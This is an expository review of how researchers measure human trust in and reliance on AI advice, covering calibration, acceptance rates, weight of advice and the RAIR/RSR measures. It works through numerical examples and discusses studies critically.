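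The main objection to the diagram is that reliability and trust have no common unit. Reliability is a share of correct results, and trust is an attitude. A researcher can put both on a scale from 0 to 100, but that doesn't give them the same unit, so nobody can say where the diagonal is. Person A in the five-aid example might be a poor judge, or she might be a good judge who avoids extreme ratings. If we stretch her ratings tenfold around 0.70, they land exactly on the diagonal. A researcher could avoid the problem by asking her how many answers out of 100 she expects each aid to get right, but that measures a belief about reliability, which may differ from trust.

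Capability is also hard to put on a single scale. Williams notes that risk analysts consider how often a system fails, how severe the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. Two legal research tools might each be right 90% of the time, but one might make mistakes that any lawyer would spot while the other invents plausible cases. A lawyer should trust the first tool more, even though both are equally reliable.

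Some tests of trust don't need a common scale. If a researcher makes an aid worse and changes nothing else, trust in it should fall. If one aid is better than another in every respect, a person who knows both should trust it more. Stretching or shifting the scale doesn't affect these tests as long as higher ratings still mean more trust and each person uses the scale consistently. Both groups of students passed these tests with the living room lights. Their trust in those lights fell when the lights became unreliable, and they ended up trusting them less than the other lights.

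But such tests can't show whether trust fell far enough, or whether someone trusts a system too much. A and B both put the five aids in the right order, so on this evidence they are equally good judges. To tell which of them judges better, a researcher would need to know what their ratings mean, or watch which aids they use.

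## How well can trust ratings be matched to a system's reliability?

Researchers usually measure trust in a system by asking people for it, through a questionnaire with many statements, a single rating, or an estimate of how often the system is right. This estimate can be compared directly with the system's true reliability because both are percentages of correct answers. Trust scores are not in that unit, although some researchers compare them with reliability anyway.

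### Questionnaires, single ratings and estimates

The best-known questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). People rate each of its twelve statements, such as "The system is reliable" or "The system is deceptive", from 1 to 7. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers on trust calibration and found this questionnaire in 16 of them.

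Nothing in the questionnaire links a score to a share of right answers, so it gives no basis for converting trust ratings into percentages. Suppose the person in the running example averages 5.6 out of 7. Dividing by 7 gives 80%, the AI's true reliability. But the scale starts at 1, and if we rescale it so that 1 becomes 0% and 7 becomes 100%, her score is 77%.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, compared people's trust ratings with an AI's reliability. The 418 participants, all in the UK, saw 15 cases in which an AI judged whether a skin lesion was a melanoma, then filled in the Trust in AI Scale, which has 30 statements rated from 1 to 5. Their average rating was 3.89, which the researchers converted to about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by 5 would have given 0.78. If the AI had been right 75% of the time, the first figure would have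 meant that participants trusted it too little, and the second that they trusted it too much.

Questionnaires also cover more than reliability. The Trust in AI Scale has subscales for qualities such as integrity and transparency, and Körber's questionnaire has items on the developers' intentions and the person's general tendency to trust. Someone's total score can therefore rise because she thinks better of the company, even if her opinion of the system's accuracy hasn't changed. Researchers could avoid this by analysing the subscales separately, but Wischnewski and colleagues found that few do.

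A single rating is cruder but quick, so researchers can repeat it after every decision. It has no natural unit either.

Estimates of the percentage correct avoid this problem, but the researcher still has to choose whether to compare them with the AI's long-run accuracy or with its accuracy on the cases the participant saw. An AI that is right 80% of the time in the long run will get 12 out of 15 cases right on average, but it may easily get 10 or 14. A participant who saw it get 10 of the 15 right and estimates 67% has counted correctly, even though her estimate is 13 points below the long-run figure.

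She also needs to find out which answers were right. In the running example, the AI agrees with her first answer in 66 of 100 cases. If nobody tells her the correct answers and she assumes her own are right, she will estimate the AI's reliability at 66%, which is 14 points too low.

A system's reliability can also be measured in several ways. Suppose an AI examines 100 skin lesions, of which 20 are melanomas. It flags 25 lesions, and 15 of those are melanomas. Then 85% of its judgements are correct, it catches 75% of the melanomas, and 60% of its warnings are correct. A patient who rates its reliability at 75% has matched only one of these figures. Ventura and colleagues compared their participants' ratings with several such figures. Average ratings for individual cases came closest to the share of correct judgements, while questionnaire scores mostly came closest to the share of melanomas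 caught. The researchers acknowledge that, with so many possible benchmarks, an average can be close to one of them by chance.

People may not distinguish between how accurate they think a prediction is and how much they trust it. For each case, Ventura and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it was, and how accurate they thought it was. Correlations between the answers ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, and the researchers suspect that participants struggled to tell the questions apart. If so, the accuracy estimate may be little more than another trust rating. But participants knew little about the AI beyond how well it seemed to do, so even someone who understood the difference might have given three similar answers.

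### Four ways to compute a match

Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time in the first half of a session and 60% in the second, and four people estimate its reliability in each half.

| | First half | Second half | Average error | Correlation with reliability | Average over the session | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **True reliability** | 0.90 | 0.60 | | | 0.75 | −0.30 |
| Ben | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | undefined | 0.75 | 0 |
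| Cara | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0 | −1 | 0.75 | +0.30 |
| Dan | 1.00 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 1 | 0.85 | −0.30 |
| Eve | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.06 |

The simplest measure is the difference between the estimate and the true reliability. Its average over the session is zero for everyone except Dan, but Ben never noticed that the aid got worse, and Cara thought it got better. If we average the absolute differences instead, Dan has the smallest average, 0.10, and Cara has the largest, 0.30. Averaging over people hides errors in the same way. If an aid is 80% reliable, and half a group estimates 60% while the other half estimates 100%, the group's average is correct even though everyone is off by 20 percentage points.

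The correlation between ratings and reliability detects Cara's mistake, but it is perfect for both Dan, whose estimates are all too high, and Eve, whose estimates hardly change with reliability. The slope distinguishes them (1 for Dan, 0.2 for Eve) but still doesn't show that Dan expects too much. Both measures should use several ratings from the same person. If each person rates only one system, the correlation also reflects differences in how generously people rate.

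The area under a trust curve, which plots each rating against time, summarises trust over a whole session. With evenly spaced ratings, the area divided by the length of the session is roughly the average rating. Yang and colleagues (2017) concluded that the area describes trust over a session better than a single questionnaire at the end. However, it is a poor measure of whether that trust matched the system's reliability. Cara's ratings give the same area as those of someone whose trust tracked the aid's reliability perfectly. The area between the trust curve and the reliability curve would show the difference, but the two curves can share a graph only if the ratings are in the same unit as reliability.

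Measuring trust before and after a known change in reliability shows whether trust moved in the right direction, as it did for both Dan and Eve. It can't show whether trust moved far enough, because trust and reliability aren't measured in a common unit.

Ratings also depend on what people saw before. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which people whose system had dropped from perfect to 80% reliability judged it less reliable than did people whose system had been at 80% throughout. Both systems were equally reliable by then, so a large fall in someone's rating may partly reflect the contrast with a perfect start.

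Researchers most often compare average trust in a more reliable system with average trust in a less reliable one. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that this comparison can't show over-trust or under-trust, and they consider correlations an improvement. Correlations are better in that they use more levels of reliability, but Dan's and Eve's perfect scores show that they have much the same weakness. Another 18 papers compare behaviour with an ideal amount of reliance, which avoids the problem of units but doesn't measure trust.

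Distances from a benchmark can mislead in a less obvious way when participants have different benchmarks. Ventura and colleagues gave each participant one of five sets of cases, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set a participant saw explained only 0.2% of the variation in questionnaire scores, but on average it explained 12.4% of the variation in the distance between those scores and the AI's performance. The researchers take the higher figures for distances as a sign that participants noticed how well the AI was doing.

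But the distances would vary even if nobody had noticed how well the AI performed. If everyone scored 0.73, the distance would be 0.07 for people whose AI was right 80% of the time and 0.13 for people whose AI was right 60% of the time. The ratings themselves are better evidence that people noticed. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in case-by-case trust and 6.8% of the variation in estimated accuracy, so those ratings varied with the AI's performance, whereas the questionnaire scores hardly did.

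### Do people with accurate estimates perform better?

In *Are Well-Calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt and colleagues (2015) had 155 students screen X-ray images with an automated aid whose reliability changed over time. They measured calibration in three ways: how accurately students perceived the aid's reliability at one point in time, how much their perception of its reliability shifted when the reliability changed, and how much their trust shifted when it changed.

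Only the accuracy of perceived reliability was significantly related to how well students did the task and how often they caught the aid's failures. Together, the three measures explained 9% of the variation in performance and 4% of the variation in catching failures. Merritt and colleagues had expected more, but they noted that a strong response to changes might not help, because people whose trust moves a great deal may be overreacting.

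The running example suggests another reason. If the person knew exactly how reliable she and the AI were, her best strategy using that knowledge alone would be to always follow the AI, which would raise her score only from 77 to 80. To do much better, she would have to recognise when the AI is wrong, and knowing its overall reliability doesn't help her do that.

### Ratings and behaviour in the same study

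In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) collected both trust ratings and decisions. Two groups of 30 lay people answered science questions, and 20 doctors made diagnoses from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems, answering each one before and after seeing the AI's answer. After each problem, they learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

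In the same study, people who gave higher trust ratings were more likely to switch to the AI's answer the next time it disagreed with them. The correlation between the previous trust rating and the share who switched ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three groups. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

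These correlations are much higher than those in most studies, mainly because of how Srinivasan and Thomason calculated them. They pooled all the decisions made at each trust level and correlated the level with the share of switches. Pooling removes most of the noise in individual decisions. Suppose the chance of switching rises steadily from 30% at trust level 0 to 70% at trust level 10, with equally many decisions at each level. The correlation between trust level and share of switches is then 1, but the correlation between trust level and individual decisions is only about 0.25.

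Pooling also combines data from different people, so a few trusting participants who always switch and a few distrustful ones who never do would produce the same rising line, even if no individual's trust ever changed. One clear advantage of the study is that participants gave each rating before the decision it was supposed to predict.

Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from features of the interaction, such as people's earlier decisions. None of their methods reliably identified when trust was high or low, so they could not replace asking people about their trust.

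People can also rely on a system that they rate as unreliable. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, people gave a chatbot that had always been wrong an average of 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but had still gone along with it on 61% of the final questions. They had been least sure of their own answers to those questions, and a poor adviser may seem better than none to someone who is guessing.

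In another of their experiments, participants without feedback followed always-wrong and always-right chatbots about equally often and rated them as similarly reliable, but gave them different ratings for deceptiveness. Questions about deception could therefore reveal differences that don't show up in people's reliability estimates or behaviour.

How well trust ratings predict reliance may depend on which dimension of trust they measure. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) recorded whether participants approved of an expert before and after they talked to an AI. Of several dimensions of trust, only trust in the AI's competence significantly predicted reliance. After adjusting for participants' initial views, trust in competence that was one standard deviation higher went with reliance that was about a fifth of a standard deviation higher. The effect is small and only just significant (p = 0.040),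 but if it holds up, adding the other dimensions into a total score would weaken the prediction.

### What a correlation of 0.43 shows

The correlation of 0.425 mentioned earlier comes from an experiment in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026). The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints that paper and reports the same result, but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance" instead of trust.

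Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. For each claim, participants chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research. After the last claim, they filled in a trust questionnaire.

Warren and colleagues report a positive correlation of 0.43 across all participants but negative correlations within each of the three groups that saw different explanations (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These results are very hard to reconcile. Such a reversal can happen when the groups differ a lot, for instance if the group that trusts the AI most also follows it most, but these groups used the AI's verdicts at similar rates (52% to 58%) and their trust didn't differ significantly. Even if the minus signs are a mistake, the correlations within the groups average only about 0.29. Someone should recheck the data before relying on the overall figure.

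If the figure is right and both measures are roughly normally distributed, then in about 64% of randomly chosen pairs of participants, the one with the higher trust score also followed the AI more often. Trust scores are therefore useful for comparing large groups but not for predicting what one person will do.

The true correlation could be stronger than the measured one, because eight decisions are a noisy sample of anyone's behaviour. With illustrative consistencies of 0.9 for the questionnaire and 0.5 for the eight decisions, where 1 means no random error, the true correlation would be about 0.63. A modest measured correlation therefore doesn't prove that trust matters little.

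The correlation also does not show that trust made people follow the AI. Participants filled in the questionnaire after the task, so some may have inferred their trust from what they had just done. Others may have both followed and trusted the AI because its verdicts matched what they already believed.

Above all, the correlation can't show whether people followed the AI when it was right. The AI was right about four of the eight claims. A participant who used only those four verdicts and one who used two right and two wrong verdicts would both have followed it half the time, and they could have identical trust scores. On average, participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, but the correlation would be the same if each had picked the same number at random. People with higher trust also reported using the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29), so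 some may have followed the AI more because they checked it less.

For this reason, Raees and Papangelis argue that trust measures can't substitute for measures of appropriate reliance. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 collected subjective ratings as well as behaviour. Collecting both is fine as long as researchers don't treat a higher rating as evidence of better decisions.

### Would a common scale solve the problem?

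Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose an experiment that would measure trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales. Participants sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt and decide what share of the work to give to a robot called Otto, which sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time. After every 20 pieces, the game stops and participants report how much they trust Otto and themselves. The researchers set the belt's speed so that each person working alone would sort 80% of the pieces.

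This design measures reliance as a percentage, which is an improvement on counting yes-or-no decisions. But the best share of the work to give Otto need not equal the share it can sort. Suppose a participant can sort every piece she receives as long as she gets no more than 80% of the total. She should then give Otto the remaining 20%, whether it can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of what it receives. If Otto can sort 80%, this gets 96% of the pieces sorted. Giving Otto 80% of the pieces to match its capability would get only 84% sorted.

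## What do acceptance rates show when the AI is known to be right or wrong?

The simplest way to measure reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the AI's. In the running example it is 81%, which overstates how much the person relied on the AI. Her first answer, given before she saw any advice, already matched the AI's in 66 of the 100 cases, and the advice changed her mind in only 15.

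Even people who never speak to each other will often agree if both are usually right. Let h be the person's accuracy on a yes-or-no task and p the AI's. If they make their mistakes independently, they agree with probability

hp + (1 − h)(1 − p).

With h = 70% and p = 80%, this comes to 62%. The figure in the running example is slightly higher because the person and the AI tend to err on the same cases. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) explains that agreement between independent judges changes linearly with the adviser's accuracy. So people who are right more than half the time will agree more with a more accurate AI, even if they ignore its advice.

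Researchers can remove this chance agreement by using the switch fraction, which counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The person switched in 15 of 34 such cases, or 44%. But the switch fraction doesn't depend on whether the answers she gave up were right or wrong. She gave up a wrong answer 11 times and a right one 4 times, and ended with 77 correct answers. If she had given up a wrong answer 3 times and a right one 12 times, her switch fraction would still be 44%, but she would have ended with 61 correct answers.

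### Weight of advice

When the task is to estimate a number, people often move only part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice, the share of that distance which the person covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who values a house at £200,000, sees an AI's estimate of £300,000 and settles on £240,000 has moved 40% of the way to the AI's estimate, so she gives the advice a weight of 0.4. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that agreement and switching do not extend to numerical tasks in this way.

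In a forecasting experiment, *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that participants gave one AI adviser an average weight of 0.38. We can't tell from this whether they relied on it too little. In the house example, the best weight in hindsight would be 0.2 if the house sold for £220,000 and 1 if it sold for £300,000. The same average could also arise if everyone moved 38% of the way to the advice, or if 38% of people adopted it fully and the rest ignored it.

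The ratio is also unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If someone starts at £299,000, gets advice of £300,000 and ends at £297,000, their weight is −2, although they barely changed their estimate. One remedy is to fit a single weight to all the rounds, which gives more influence to rounds where the first estimate was far from the advice.

These measures all describe how much people rely on an AI, but not how much they should rely on it. For this reason, Raees and Papangelis excluded from their review any study that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy.

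### Splitting acceptance by whether the AI was right

A researcher who knows the correct answers can calculate acceptance rates separately for correct and incorrect advice. The over-reliance rate is the share of incorrect advice that a person accepts, and the under-reliance rate is the share of correct advice that the person rejects. Accepting advice here means only that the person's final answer matches the AI's.

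In the running example, the AI is wrong in 20 cases. The person accepts its answer in 12 of them, so her over-reliance rate is 60%. The AI is right in the other 80 cases, and she rejects its answer in 11, so her under-reliance rate is 14%.

An over-reliance rate of 60% looks alarming. But in 8 of those 12 cases she had made the same mistake unaided, and the AI led her astray in only 4. She would have had an over-reliance rate of 40% if she had never looked at the advice at all. Here is how she compares with people who use the same first answers and the same advice differently:

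| What the person does | Agreement | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ignores the AI | 66% | 8 of 20 (40%) | 22 of 80 (28%) | 70% |
| Switches as in the running example | 81% | 12 of 20 (60%) | 11 of 80 (14%) | 77% |
| Copies the AI | 100% | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 80% |
| Always picks the right answer when the two differ | 88% | 8 of 20 (40%) | 0 of 80 (0%) | 92% |

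Even someone who resolves every disagreement correctly has an over-reliance rate of 40%, because in 8 cases she and the AI are both wrong and don't disagree. It is therefore fairer to compare people with others who do the same task without the AI than with a target of zero. The advice raised the person's acceptance of wrong answers by 20 percentage points, from 40% to 60%, and her acceptance of correct answers by about 14 points, from 72.5% to 86%.

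When the AI is usually right, the over-reliance rate is also less precise than the under-reliance rate, because it is based on the AI's few mistakes. If we treat the 20 cases where the AI is wrong as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the person's over-reliance rate is about 39% to 78%, compared with about 8% to 23% for her under-reliance rate.

### One name for several measures

Researchers don't all calculate over-reliance in this way. In a study of question-answering teams, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) counts it only among cases where people were right at first, and reports that the AI misled them in 1.7% of these. The person in the running example was right at first in 70 cases and the AI misled her in 4 of them, so by that method her rate is about 6% instead of 60%. (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues also start from the first answer in their two measures, RAIR and RSR.)

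*Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures over-reliance as the share of cases with wrong AI advice in which the participant's final answer was also wrong. On a yes-or-no task, this equals the share of wrong advice that participants accepted. But the study's 140 participants sorted news items into three categories, so a participant could reject the AI's wrong answer and still count as over-relying, for example by choosing "business" when the AI's answer was "politics" and the right answer was "entertainment".

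In some of the study's conditions, the AI didn't recommend an answer. As an "analyzer" it gave evidence for and against each category, and as a "devil's advocate" it argued against whatever the participant had chosen. In these conditions, the over-reliance rate is the participants' error rate on items that the AI's model got wrong. The better of the two AIs was right on 90% of the 20 items, so the over-reliance rate of each participant who used it depended on only two items.

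*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) defines over-reliance as accepting a larger share of all the advice than the AI gets right. Anyone who does so must have accepted at least one wrong answer. The person in the running example accepts 81% of the advice and the AI is right 80% of the time, so she over-relies by one percentage point on this definition. Someone who accepted all 20 wrong answers and 60 of the right ones wouldn't be over-relying, because she would have accepted exactly 80% of the advice.

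### From acceptance to accuracy

On a yes-or-no task, there are only two ways to end with a correct answer: accept correct advice or reject wrong advice. Final accuracy is therefore

p × (acceptance of correct advice) + (1 − p) × (rejection of wrong advice),

where p is again the AI's accuracy. For the running example this gives 0.8 × 69/80 + 0.2 × 8/20 = 0.69 + 0.08 = 77%, as it should. The formula fails when there are more than two possible answers, because someone can reject a wrong answer and choose another wrong one.

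When the AI is usually right, a person's accuracy depends much more on how often they accept correct advice than on how often they reject wrong advice. If the AI is right 80% of the time, accepting one more percentage point of the correct advice adds as much accuracy as rejecting four more points of the wrong advice. If the AI is right 90% of the time, it adds as much as rejecting nine more points. A person can therefore become more accurate while getting much worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

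The arithmetic also works backwards. Schoeffer and colleagues show that three totals (the AI's accuracy, the agreement rate and the final accuracy) are enough to recover the split on a yes-or-no task. The share of all cases in which the person accepted correct advice is

(agreement + final accuracy + p − 1) / 2,

which for the running example is (0.81 + 0.77 + 0.80 − 1) / 2 = 69%. So an agreement rate is useful after all if a study reports the two accuracies with it.

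They apply this to a 2021 experiment by Liu, Lai and Tan. The AI was right about 67% of the time, and participants who saw its advice with a fixed explanation agreed with it in 86% of cases and were right in 61.5%. These totals imply that participants accepted about 85% of the correct advice and 87% of the wrong advice, so they showed no sign of being able to tell when the AI was wrong.

### Higher accuracy without better judgement

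Schoeffer and colleagues separate how often people accept an AI's answers from how well they choose which ones to accept. Their diagram plots the agreement rate on the horizontal axis and final accuracy on the vertical axis, and each agreement rate allows a range of accuracies. Suppose the AI is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a person accepts its answer in 81. Her final score can range from 61 correct answers, if she accepts all 20 of the AI's wrong answers, to 99, if she accepts all 80 right ones and one wrong one.

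Within this range there is a line for people who can't tell good advice from bad. They accept both equally often, so if A is their agreement rate, their expected accuracy is

(1 − p) + (2p − 1)A.

For an 80% accurate AI, this is 20% + 0.6A, or 68.6% at an agreement rate of 81%. The person in the running example was right 77% of the time, so she did better than someone who accepted the same amount of advice at random.

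The line slopes upwards whenever the AI is right more than half the time. If people on the line accept an 80% accurate AI's advice 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 6 points, even though they have learned nothing about when the AI is wrong. On average they can't do better than the AI, and they match it only if they accept all its advice. In a small study they may still beat it by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right on 7 of 10 questions and someone accepts 7 of its answers at random, that person will outscore the AI about 18% of the time.

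They illustrate the problem with two imaginary kinds of explanation, for an AI that is right in 70 cases out of 100:

| | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No explanation | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| First kind of explanation | 30 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 60% |
| Second kind of explanation | 60 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 60% |

Both explanations raise accuracy by 10 points. With the first, people reject all of the AI's wrong advice, but they still reject more than half of its correct advice. With the second, they accept all of its wrong advice, and accuracy rises only because they accept much more of its correct advice. A researcher who reported accuracy alone would find the two equally effective.

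For someone who already has some discernment, the effect of a push towards acceptance depends on how often the AI is right in the cases where she currently rejects its advice, rather than on its overall accuracy. In the running example, the AI is right in 11 of those 19 cases. If a more confident tone persuaded her to accept its advice in a random half of them, she would on average gain 5.5 correct answers and lose 4. Her accuracy would rise to 78.5%, and her over-reliance rate would rise from 60% to 80%. But if she had rejected 4 correct answers and 15 wrong ones, the same push would have lowered her accuracy, even with an equally accurate AI.

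Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of reliance, which runs from 0 to 1 across the attainable range. They recommend it for comparing studies whose AIs differ in accuracy, but a gap between two studies' scores may reflect only that difference. For example, someone who accepts 90% of the advice at random scores 0.2 if the AI is right 80% of the time and 0.4 if it is right 60% of the time, though her judgement is equally poor in both cases. Researchers could correct for this by comparing each score with the one that random acceptance would produce.

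The framework may help explain an odd result in *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023). In the study, 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI too little, while those who underestimated themselves did better. When a tutorial corrected the underestimators' view of themselves, they relied on the AI less appropriately and performed worse. If the AI was better at the task than they were, their low opinion of themselves may simply have led them to accept more of its advice.

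### What happens in real experiments?

The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* clearly shows the same pattern. Its 240 participants overrode about 40% of the AI's wrong advice, with or without explanations. They judged whether a used car's asking price was reasonable or too high, and saw the AI's verdict at the same time as the photographs and technical details (a concurrent protocol). Each participant judged 16 cars, and the AI was right about 12 of them.

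All participants saw the AI's overall verdict. Some also saw a short explanation, and some saw two further verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical details.

| What participants saw | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall verdict | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Overall and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
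| Overall verdict with explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Overall and separate verdicts with explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

The most informative display raised accuracy by 5 percentage points over the plainest one. Participants accepted about 10 points more of the correct advice and about 8 points more of the wrong advice, which is close to what would happen if they had only become more willing to agree. All four groups were less accurate than the AI, so they would have improved more by always following its advice.

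Explanations on their own look slightly better. They raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, while rejection of wrong advice fell by only 2.3 points, which could easily be chance. The higher acceptance added about 3.5 points to accuracy, and the lower rejection took away about 0.6. Explanations may still have made participants worse at catching errors, since each participant saw only four wrong verdicts and the data are compatible with rejection falling to roughly 32% or rising to 44%. The effect of explanations on acceptance of correct advice also did not differ significantly from their effect on acceptance of wrong advice.

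Seeing the AI's two partial verdicts made participants more likely to accept its advice when the verdicts agreed, but made almost no difference when they disagreed. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement gave no indication of whether the advice was correct. When participants could see that the verdicts agreed, they accepted 80.0% of correct advice, compared with 70.8% when the verdicts were hidden, but rejected only 25.0% of wrong advice, compared with 37.5%.

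The study defines "appropriate reliance" as a correct final decision. On a yes-or-no task this is the same thing as accuracy, so its finding that explanations increased appropriate reliance means only that people got more answers right. The split rates are much more informative. (Signal detection theory goes further, with separate measures of how well people tell good advice from bad and how readily they accept it.)

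Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found something similar in a larger set of over 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They also had results for people working without advice. Their estimates imply that advice made people about 5.5 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and about 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong. People moved towards the AI by nearly the same amount in both cases. They still gained about 3 points overall, because the AI was right 77% of the time.

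Acceptance can be much higher when people choose to consult the AI. In one experiment from *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 359 people answered reasoning questions and could ask a chatbot for help. Those who used it followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Shaw and Nave call adopting a chatbot's answers without thinking for oneself "cognitive surrender".

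These figures cover only the questions on which people used the chatbot, and they may have used it most when they were unsure. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* gives an accuracy of about 31% when the chatbot was wrong. That is higher than the roughly 20% who rejected its wrong answers, probably because the 31% includes people who never asked it.

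The 79.8% may also overstate the chatbot's influence. The questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test (Wharton Executive Education, 2026), a set of puzzles that each have a tempting but wrong answer. If the chatbot gave the tempting answer, some of the people who followed it would have made the same mistake without it, but the acceptance rate alone can't show how many. The person in the running example would have done so in 8 of her 12 cases.

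## What is learned by recording the person's answer before the advice?

A person's first answer shows whether wrong advice misled her or only confirmed her own mistake. Schemmer and colleagues think the difference also matters ethically, because an AI that persuades a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis causes harm she would not have caused alone.

### Eight combinations

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The table shows how the common definition (accept correct advice, reject incorrect advice) classifies each one, and what Schemmer and colleagues call it.

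| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Common definition | Name based on the first answer | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct AI reliance | 11 |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | incorrect self-reliance | 11 |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance | 8 |
| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | incorrect AI reliance | 4 |
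| right | right | right | appropriate | none | 58 |
| right | right | wrong | under-reliance | none | 0 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | none | 8 |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | none | 0 |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the last four rows, where the person's first answer matches the AI's advice. If the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she changes it, she has followed neither her first answer nor the advice. They regard correcting a shared mistake as collaboration, which affects the team's results but isn't reliance.

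This reasoning assumes only two possible answers. If there are four, a person may choose B and the AI may recommend C when the right answer is D. They disagree, but both are wrong, so the case doesn't count as reliance on the AI or on the person's own judgment.

The four remaining rows give two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

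RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

RAIR is how often a person corrects a wrong first answer when the AI gives her the right one. RSR is how often she keeps a right first answer when the AI gives her a wrong one. In the running example, RAIR is 11/22 = 0.50 and RSR is 8/12 = 0.67. A perfect score is 1 on both, though Schemmer and colleagues expect nobody to reach it, partly because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could spot.

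Researchers often report two other measures with these. The switch fraction is 15/34 = 0.44 here. Accuracy under initial disagreement, the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the right answer, is 19/34 = 0.56. The next table compares her with people who handle the same 34 disagreements differently.

| What the person does when the AI disagrees | RAIR | RSR | Switch fraction | Accuracy under initial disagreement |
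|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never switches | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Switches as in the running example | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Tosses a coin (on average) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always switches | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Switches only when the AI is right | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 1 |

Someone who never changes her mind has a perfect RSR, so a high RSR may only mean that she is stubborn, and the two ratios have to be read together. They add up to 1 for people who switch equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. In the running example they add up to 1.17, because the person switches in 50% of the cases where she should and 33% of those where she shouldn't.

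The rate of over-reliance also depends on the denominator. She followed the AI from a right answer to a wrong one in 4 cases. That is 33% of the cases that RSR covers, but 12% of all initial disagreements, the denominator in Raees and Papangelis's formula for over-reliance.

### From the two ratios to a verdict

Schemmer and colleagues call the pair of ratios the "appropriateness of reliance". They reserve "appropriate reliance" for any pair that produces complementary performance. To see what that requires, start with the AI's 80 correct answers. The person adds the 8 cases in which she rightly kept her own answer, and loses the 11 in which she wrongly did so:

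80 + 8 − 11 = 77.

To beat the AI, she has to gain more than she loses, so

RSR × 12 > (1 − RAIR) × 22.

She doesn't meet this condition, because 8 is less than 11. Schemmer and colleagues give it as the test of complementary performance, but it compares the team only with the AI. When the person is better than the AI, the team must also beat the person's first answers. Their own experiment shows why this second comparison matters.

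### Fake hotel reviews

For this experiment, Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes written by crowd workers, and analysed the data of 199. Each participant judged a review, saw the AI's verdict, and judged again. About half also saw the words that had most influenced the AI highlighted in the text. After two practice reviews with feedback, participants judged 16 more without learning the correct answers. The AI was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers chose the 16 reviews so that it was right about only 8.

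| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---:|---:|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The group with highlighted words had a higher RAIR, though the difference was only just significant (p = 0.05). RSR did not differ significantly (p = 0.54). Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the explanations reduced under-reliance and didn't simply make participants switch more often, which would also have lowered RSR. But the reported test is compatible with anything from a fall in RSR of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 5, so RSR may have fallen by as much as RAIR rose.

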